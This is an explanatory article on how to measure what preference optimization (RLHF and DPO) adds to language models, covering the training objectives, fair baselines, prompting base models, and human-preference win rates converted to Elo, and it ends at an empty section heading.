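# Measuring how much capability preference optimization adds to language models

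## What preference optimization is and what counts as a capability gain

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements about which of two or more answers is better. Developers apply it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Developers have since used some version of RLHF to train most leading chat models.

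How much preference optimization appears to add depends on the measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the same InstructGPT scored 55.2%, barely above the 54.9% for the GPT-3 of its own size and far below the 78.1% for the large GPT-3.

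People still want a number for the gain. AI safety researchers dispute whether RLHF sped up AI capabilities as well as making models better behaved, and the size of the gain bears directly on that dispute. Forecasters need it too, because projections based only on the growth of pre-training miss whatever the later stages contribute. Early evidence seemed to suggest a large gain. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size, and the training run for their largest model took under 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. They limited their claim about cost-effectiveness to the kinds of task their customers brought.

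### The training sequence

A base model is a model that has only been pre-trained, and it continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models correctly name George W. Bush. The base model then runs on into unrelated fragments of web pages about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights, while Tülu 3 gives Bush's dates in office and stops.

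All training after pre-training goes by the name of post-training. It usually has three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, with the same next-word objective as pre-training.
- Preference optimization trains it on judgements of which answer is better. Lambert associates this stage mainly with style, along with "a smaller bump in capabilities".
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. Nobody's preferences enter into it.

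The order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B, an open model, went through the stages in the order above. The makers of Apertus 1.5 8B, also an open model, put reinforcement learning before preference optimization and finished with a further alignment stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes some Olmo 3 models whose makers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

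The effect of preference optimization is even harder to isolate in some 2026 recipes. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 was distilled from nine separately trained specialist models, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. Such a pipeline may contain no two checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that differ only by preference optimization.

### How RLHF and DPO work

RLHF normally starts from the SFT model. Developers sample several answers to the same prompt and ask a person to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine answers at a time, so one ranking could yield up to 36 pairs of answers to compare.

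Those pairs train a second network, the reward model. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, so that it produces one number for a prompt and answer instead of more text. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one they liked less. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers $y_w$. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores 2 points higher, the prediction is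 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which only differences between scores matter, so the reward model learns the relative merit of answers. When both answers to a maths question are wrong, the rater can still prefer one, and that preference trains the reward model like any other.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as:

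$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset and answers that the model generates. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and it is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text,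 unlike anything the reward model was trained on, that happens to score highly.

Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. They also added a third term that kept the model accurate on pre-training text, because without it scores fell on several benchmarks, a drop they called an "alignment tax".

The objective has an exact solution, and the solution matters for the question of capability:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

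$\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the objective, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. Small differences in reward can change these probabilities a lot. At $\beta = 0.02$, an answer 1,000 times rarer than its rival becomes equally likely once its reward is higher by $0.02 \times \ln 1000$, or about 0.14. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap means raters prefer it just 53% of the time. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but this is how an answer the model almost never gave could become its usual one without the model gaining any answer it lacked before.

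Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model directly:

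$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other than it was under the starting model. Developers can use a fixed set of comparisons and don't need to generate new answers during training, which makes DPO much simpler to run.

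### The quantity to measure

The gain from preference optimization is a difference between two models on one measure:

$$\Delta = M(\text{model after}) - M(\text{model before})$$

$M$ might be an exam score or a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the base model, the test questions, the prompt wording, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that post-training can aim at preference quality, more reliable reasoning, less harmful output or cheaper deployment. Each of these goals calls for a different $M$.

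A hypothetical example shows how much the choices matter. Suppose a developer saves one model at three points and tests each copy on the same exam twice, once with only the questions in the prompt and once with a few worked examples added. Raters also compare each copy with the same rival model.

| Checkpoint | Exam, question only | Exam, worked examples in prompt | Win rate against rival |
|---|---|---|---|
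| Base model | 30% | 52% | 10% |
| After SFT | 50% | 53% | 40% |
| After RLHF | 54% | 53% | 65% |

A headline could correctly report any of several gains from RLHF here, depending on the baseline and the measure. On the exam without worked examples in the prompt, the RLHF model scores 24 points above the base model but only 4 above the SFT model, because SFT had already added 20. With worked examples, the gain is 1 point or zero, depending on the baseline. The gain in win rate is 55 points or 25, again depending on the baseline.

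### Usability gains and capability gains

The two exam columns differ because the base model could already do most of the work, but only with help. A usability gain lets a user more easily or reliably get what the model could already produce. A capability gain improves what the model can produce under the best practical prompting and sampling. In the invented example, the exam improvement is almost all usability.

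The measured gain from preference optimization can depend on the prompt and on which model is used for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the task is to label a snippet of text as positive or negative. With no examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 59.2% right and the InstructGPT of the same size got 81.2%, a gain of 22 points. With 15 labelled examples in the prompt, the gain disappeared, with GPT-3 at 84.2% and InstructGPT at 83.8%. A model with SFT alone scored 87.3% with no examples, so RLHF seems to have lowered accuracy by about 6 points. But that difference doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes through the demonstration data, while InstructGPT started from a different SFT model trained for two passes with some pre-training text mixed in.

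Lambert has long held that post-training mostly extracts potential from the base model. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed only the post-training. He now thinks this view probably holds only for lighter recipes, because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute used for frontier models. The 13-point rise does not show whether post-training drew out existing ability or added new ability. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that better performance alone is not enough evidence that a model can do anything new.

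The distinction is easy to apply at the extremes and hard in the middle. One difficulty is that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every string of words, so strictly it "could already produce" almost anything. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search, but someone has to choose that budget. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) classes reinforcement learning as amplification of something already there whether a solution turns up once in five attempts or once in 100,000. These cases are very different for a user, who needs four attempts for a better-than-even chance of seeing the solution in the first case and about 69,000 in the second.

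Sampling also helps only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Ouyang and colleagues report that the large GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code correctly about half the time. A programmer who can check the answer can ask again with little effort. But a beginner can't tell which answers are correct, so a model that is right every time gives them something that repeated sampling of the old one did not.

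Researchers also disagree about whether reliability is part of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only when the chance of solving it passes a set threshold. With an 80% threshold, a rise from 30% to 90% is a new capability. Under Li and Liu's definition, the same rise is elicitation, meaning that training has made the model reliably show an ability it already had. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It requires a capability to survive small changes in the wording of the prompt, but it counts a capability that appears only with the right prompting or steering as latent rather than absent.

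Long tasks make the problem worse, because reliability compounds. Suppose a task has 200 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently. If training raises reliability from 90% to 99% per step, the chance of finishing the task rises from less than one in a billion to about 13%. Each step shows only a usability gain, because the model could already complete it 90% of the time. But the whole task was out of reach before and now takes a handful of attempts, which is a capability gain by the definition above. The same training can therefore count as either kind of gain, depending on the length of the task and the number of attempts the analyst allows, and a claim that preference optimization added capability is hard to interpret without both.

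## Choosing the model to compare against

At least four models could provide the "before" score, and the comparison measures something different with each. The table uses the invented exam from the previous section, on which the RLHF model scored 54% with only the question in the prompt. The 52% in the bottom row is a new invented number.

| Comparison model | What the comparison measures | Its score | Gain to 54% |
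|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a bare question | The effect of all post-training on someone who just types a question | 30% | 24 points |
| Base model with a well-made prompt | What all post-training adds beyond good prompting | 52% | 2 points |
| SFT model | What preference optimization adds after SFT | 50% | 4 points |
| SFT model with the same extra data or compute | What the preference judgements add beyond more training | 52% | 2 points |

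Only a comparison with an SFT model isolates the effect of preference optimization. A comparison with the base model also includes the effect of SFT, and of RLVR if the developer used it. Many published gains attributed to RLHF come from the whole post-training sequence, because developers often release a base model and a finished chat model but no checkpoint in between.

The SFT model should be the exact checkpoint from which preference optimization started. Another SFT model from the same developer may have been trained on different data or for more epochs. Such differences made the InstructGPT sentiment scores hard to interpret.

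Even when the baseline is the right checkpoint, a gain may not come from the preference judgements, because preference optimization also adds new prompts, new answers and more training steps, any of which could help on its own. A simple control is to continue SFT on only the preferred answer from each pair. If a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, for instance, the control will get much of the benefit of imitating it, and the remaining difference between the control and the preference-optimized model is a better estimate of what the judgements added.

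This control is easy to match to DPO, which can use the same pairs for the same number of passes. It is harder to match to RLHF, which also uses compute to train a reward model and generate fresh answers. The analyst then has to say whether the two models were trained with equal data or equal compute, since they can't easily have both.

### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

Base models often do badly on bare questions for reasons that have little to do with their ability to work out the answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, observed base models repeating the question, adding background to it, inventing further questions, or answering in a way people dislike. A grader may mark all of these as failures.

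Four faults in the set-up are especially common:

- The prompt contains no examples. The base model then has to guess from the question alone that an answer should follow, and in what form.
- The prompt uses the wrong chat template. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. A chat model has trained on its own template, but the same markers may mean little to the base model. The reverse mistake, testing a chat model without its template, makes the gain look too small.
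- The grader cannot parse the answer. Many maths graders look for a final answer in a particular format, such as inside a LaTeX box, and mark a correct answer wrong if it appears anywhere else.
- Nothing stops the model. Post-training teaches a model to produce a special token when it has finished. A base model may answer correctly and then write a new question and answer that one too, so a grader that reads the last number in the text will pick up the wrong one.

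Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems both before and after training. The grader can read 70% of its answers before training and 98% afterwards, regardless of whether they are right. The measured score rises from 42% to 59%, an apparent gain of 17 points that comes entirely from formatting.

Errors of this size seem to have affected several well-known results. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official score or a standardized evaluation. In most of the papers this starting score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

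One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 28.8 points when the reward depended on correct answers, by 21.4 when it was random, and by 16.4 when it depended only on the answer's format. But these gains started from a baseline of about 49%, whereas the same model scored 64.3% in the standardized evaluation. Measured from 64.3%, the gains are about 14 points for correct answers, 6 for random rewards and 1 for format rewards.

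These corrected gains are rough because they correct only the baseline model's score. If the better set-up would also have raised the trained model's score, the true gain is larger than the corrected one. Finding out would require rerunning both models under the same set-up, but as far as the critics knew, the trained models had not been released. The corrected numbers are therefore good evidence that the published gains are unreliable, but weaker evidence of how large the real gains are.

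Answer format alone could reverse a result. According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, another of the seven papers tested models on GSM8K school maths word problems, using an answer format that the untrained model often failed to follow. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one.

All seven papers are about RLVR or related methods that reward a model without human preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to preference optimization. It may apply even more strongly when people or another model judge the answers, because a judge will probably mark down a correct answer followed by a page of unrelated text.

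### How far a prompt can take the base model

URIAL, by Lin and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to give base models a fair prompt. It puts the same text before every question, with instructions for a helpful and honest assistant followed by three example questions and answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, often a numbered list, and a short closing summary. The answer about torture politely declines. The prompt is 671 words long and changes none of the model's parameters.

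Lin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of all six scores. "Simple template" means a prompt without examples that only marks where the answer should begin.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Post-trained version |
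|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

For Llama-2-7B, the prompt shrank the gap from 1.57 points to 0.14. Almost all of the remaining gap was in safety, where URIAL scored 4.29 and the RLHF model 5.00. On the other five measures, URIAL averaged 4.34 and the RLHF model 4.36. The same experiment shows the value of an SFT baseline. Vicuna-7B, which another team made from Llama-2-7B with SFT alone, averaged 4.46, 0.01 below the RLHF model. Meta did not start RLHF from Vicuna, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that RLHF produced most of the 1.57-point gap.

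The experiment also suggests why so little prompting was enough. Lin and colleagues took answers from the 7B Llama-2 chat model and checked which token (a word or piece of a word) the base model would have put at each position. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However" and "Remember". But the test helps the base model, because at each position it continues an answer the chat model has already begun.

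There are good reasons to doubt that URIAL is equivalent to post-training. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps. They also wrote both the test set and the prompt, and the prompt copies a style that may raise scores from a GPT-4 judge even when the answers are no better.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models, using an established test called MT-Bench. In each MT-Bench conversation, the model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The paper compared URIAL with the developers' own instruction-following versions of the models, so the score gaps again cover all of post-training.

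| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: post-trained | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did about as well as post-training on Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original experiment, but clearly worse on the newer Llama models and on GPT-4. The gaps were largest in the second turn, partly because all of URIAL's examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

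A search through 100 candidate examples found three additions to the URIAL prompt that raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of its gap to the post-trained model. Compared with the original prompt, the measured gain from post-training would have been almost three times as large. The search picked examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, so 7.81 is probably slightly inflated. On a different test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same additions raised the win rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

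Adding more examples did not close the rest of the gap, and first-turn scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 random examples. Badly constructed examples were worse than no examples. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 without examples, 5.90 when the prompt contained the example questions without their answers, and 4.13 when the example questions were given answers to unrelated kinds of questions.

Scores also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word. At that setting and with no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the base model did worse, while the post-trained version scored about the same. An analyst who samples both models at temperature 1 to treat them equally will therefore overestimate the gain in capability.

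Using the same prompt and sampling settings for each model, as the previous section described, is the right way to measure a usability gain for people who use those settings. Measuring a capability gain requires finding the best prompt and settings for each model, with equal effort spent on each search.

### Giving both models the same preparation

Prompting may still leave the base model at a disadvantage, because post-training often includes practice at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a new multiple-choice exam, even if it has never seen the exam's questions and has learned no new facts about the subjects.

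Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before testing any of them. They tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe pre-training practices that brought the training data closer to the tests. The main tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and GSM8K. They fine-tuned each model for three passes over the relevant data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

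At equal pre-training compute, the newer models initially led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. After the shared fine-tuning, the lead was 0.5 points on both, too small to distinguish from zero.

A further experiment shows that the method can remove an advantage whose cause is known. Using only the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the originals, similar to the newer models' lead. When the copies and originals then both received the full preparation, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

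Changing the question format was enough to create or nearly remove the newer models' lead. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag normally test a base model by checking which of four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In that format, the newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the four options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, removing the list of options cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

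*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar pattern within a single pre-training run. The model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, but at multiple-choice questions only after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until the last stage of pre-training. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss facts that a base model would state correctly if asked to finish a sentence.

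Base models also differ in how much of their training text resembles benchmark questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pre-training text by scoring web documents on their similarity to benchmark questions. A base model trained this way starts out better prepared for the benchmark, so post-training has less to add. The same preference data could then seem to help one base model much more than another.

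An SFT model and its preference-trained successor have the same pre-training, so pre-training doesn't explain a difference in their scores. But if the preference data contains many exam-like prompts, the successor may score higher partly because it has had extra training on exam-like tasks. Fine-tuning both models on the same exam-like data before testing them can show how much of the successor's lead depends on that extra training.

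The gap in exam scores may disappear because training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems overwrote much of what preference optimization did, including a real improvement. An analyst can check for this by comparing the two models' ordinary conversation before and after the maths training. If the preference-trained model has also lost its advantage there, the closed exam gap is weak evidence about whether preference optimization added capability.

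The choice of preparation data matters too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. They also point out that MMLU's training questions are mostly about reading comprehension, while the exam tests general knowledge.

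The alternative method starts with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer without using the answer key. Changing the starting question moved the MATH-500 score by less than one percentage point.

Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning with SFT, RLVR or both. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared once every model had the same preparation. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's answers and kept a consistent lead, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

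The 27-point gain also depends mostly on the baseline. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning on the test questions, so the resulting model is no longer a base model, and its accuracy doesn't show that a user could have got the same performance by prompting the base model. The result does show that a short training run that takes little compute can reach the same accuracy as more elaborate ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the elaborate runs taught new reasoning, but the accuracy after preparation is a poor estimate of how useful the base model was beforehand.

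### A procedure for a fair baseline

1. Decide which claim to test. For a claim about preference optimization, use the exact SFT checkpoint from which it started, and train a second SFT model on the preferred answers with matched data or compute. Report the base model separately, as a measure of post-training as a whole.
2. Find a good prompt and good sampling settings for each model. Spend the same effort on both, and use practice questions that are not in the test. For a base model, try at least a simple template, a handful of well-written examples and temperature zero. Give follow-up questions in the examples if the test has them.
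3. Set a stopping rule, then read a sample of the answers that the grader marked wrong for each model. Count the ones that were correct but unreadable, cut off, or followed by unrelated text, and fix the set-up until these are rare for both.
4. Compare the baseline with the developer's official score or an independent one. If it is several points lower, find out why before reporting any gain, and rerun both models after every correction.
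5. If the test has an unusual format, or the later model has had more practice at it, fine-tune both models on the same task data and test them again. Report the gap before and after, since the first describes the models as users get them and the second removes much of the advantage of practice.
6. Publish the prompts, settings and individual answers, and the model weights where possible, so that someone else can rerun both sides of the comparison.

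## Measuring the gain by human preference

The most direct way to measure what preference optimization adds is to show people answers from a model before and after it, and ask which they prefer. This method needs no answer key, so it works for emails, stories and advice, where exams are of little use. But preference optimization trains a model to produce answers people prefer, which is almost exactly what this method measures, so a high win rate is easy to misread.

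### How to run a comparison

1. Draw prompts from the kind of task the claim is about, and make sure neither model has trained on them. If the prompts come from customers, set aside whole customers, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other.
2. Sample an answer from each model, using the prompt wording and sampling settings chosen for the baseline in the previous section.
3. Hide which model wrote which answer, and randomize which one appears first, since raters may favour a position.
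4. Give raters written criteria and let them choose either answer or a tie. Have several people judge some of the same pairs, to see how often they agree.
5. Compute the win rate and its interval, and say how ties were counted.

For a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A win rate of 58% from 100 comparisons has an interval of 48% to 68%, so it does not show that either model is better. From 400 comparisons, the interval is 53% to 63%. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

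How ties are counted can change the reported win rate a lot. If model A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 20 and 50 are ties, A's win rate is 30% with ties included in the total, 60% with them dropped, and 55% with each counted as half a win.

Careless or uncertain raters pull the win rate towards 50%. If they choose at random on a fifth of the pairs, a model that gives the better answer to every prompt will win only 90% of the time.

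### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. The reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts. Most of these prompts came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. The test prompts came from other customers, whose prompts were not used in training.

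The roughly 40 contractors who labelled the training data also did the main evaluation. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to a prompt, with ties allowed. They were instructed to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers and, in borderline cases, to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's judgement per comparison in most cases.

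To put every model on one chart, they measured each model's win rate against the same reference, the 175B SFT model, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the group. They also compared some models directly:

- Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. This held even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, meaning one with worked examples.
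- They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons.
- Against the 175B GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the 175B InstructGPT won 71 ± 4%.

The ranges are 95% intervals, about as wide as 500 independent comparisons would give.

In one published example of the choice raters often faced, the prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe with instructions to bake the dish for 20 to 25 minutes. The 175B InstructGPT also gave the baking instruction, but then listed the ingredients, with mostly made-up quantities. A rater could easily prefer the second answer, but that preference would not show which model knows more about cooking.

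Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the models had learned only the tastes of the raters who trained them. They used the same vendors to hire a second group of raters who had produced no training data and had not taken the first group's screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. Raters within each group agreed with one another fairly often, 73% of the time in the original group and 77% in the new one.

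The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, which were usually not phrased as instructions. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

The mix of tasks remained narrow. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 ± 4% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79 ± 4%. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because the collections emphasize tasks that are easy to grade automatically,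 which customers seldom asked for. A test of those tasks could have ranked the models differently.

### Converting win rates to a common scale

Win rates of 85% and 71% are hard to compare directly, because a point near 100% represents a larger difference than a point near 50%. The Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the reward model, puts them on one scale. It gives each model a rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is:

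$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_A-R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Equal Elo ratings mean a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts reward model scores to the same scale, at about 174 Elo points for each point of reward.

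The gap between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3 is $400\log_{10}(0.85/0.15)$, or about 301 points. When GPT-3 is given the few-shot prompt, the gap is $400\log_{10}(0.71/0.29)$, or about 156 points. The prompt alone therefore closes about 145 of the 301 points, or 48%. Allowing for the error in both win rates, and treating the errors as independent, the share is between about 35% and 62%.

To find this prompt, two of the researchers each spent only an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best candidates. The winner was the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. A more thorough search might have closed more of the gap.

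The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each model has a single rating that applies against every opponent. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.
- The comparisons use the same mix of prompts, the same kind of raters and the same treatment of ties.
- The comparisons are independent of each other, so that the intervals are right.

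We can check the first assumption against other win rates for the 175B InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against "our baseline", apparently the 175B SFT model.

| Opponent of the 175B InstructGPT | Win rate | Elo lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 301 | 263 to 346 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71% | 156 | 123 to 191 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 176 | 159 to 195 |
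| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% | 220 | 182 to 263 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% | 230 | 191 to 275 |

The model fine-tuned on FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with the baseline, which puts it 149 rating points below the baseline. If ratings added up, InstructGPT would lead the FLAN model by 176 + 149 = 325 points and win 87% of the time, but InstructGPT won only 78% of their direct comparisons. For T0, the same calculation predicts 88%, but InstructGPT won 79%. Both gaps are too large to be sampling error alone, so either the single-rating assumption fails or the comparisons differed in some other way, such as how they counted ties. Either way, the 48% is only a rough estimate.

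Ratings from different experiments are even harder to combine. Bai and colleagues found that some of their models' ratings were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They thought this was mainly because they had stopped using a sampling method that leaves out the least likely words. They had dropped it because their RLHF models gave better answers without it. They also suspected that the raters had changed, or had come to expect more after talking mostly to better models.

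An Elo lead is also weak evidence of how much better the answers are. Suppose two models give identical answers, except that one always adds a stray comma. Careful raters would prefer the other every time, and a 100% win rate corresponds to an infinite Elo lead. The scale measures how consistently people prefer one model, so a small improvement that everyone notices can raise the score more than a large one that few raters recognize.

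### Separating prompting, SFT and RLHF

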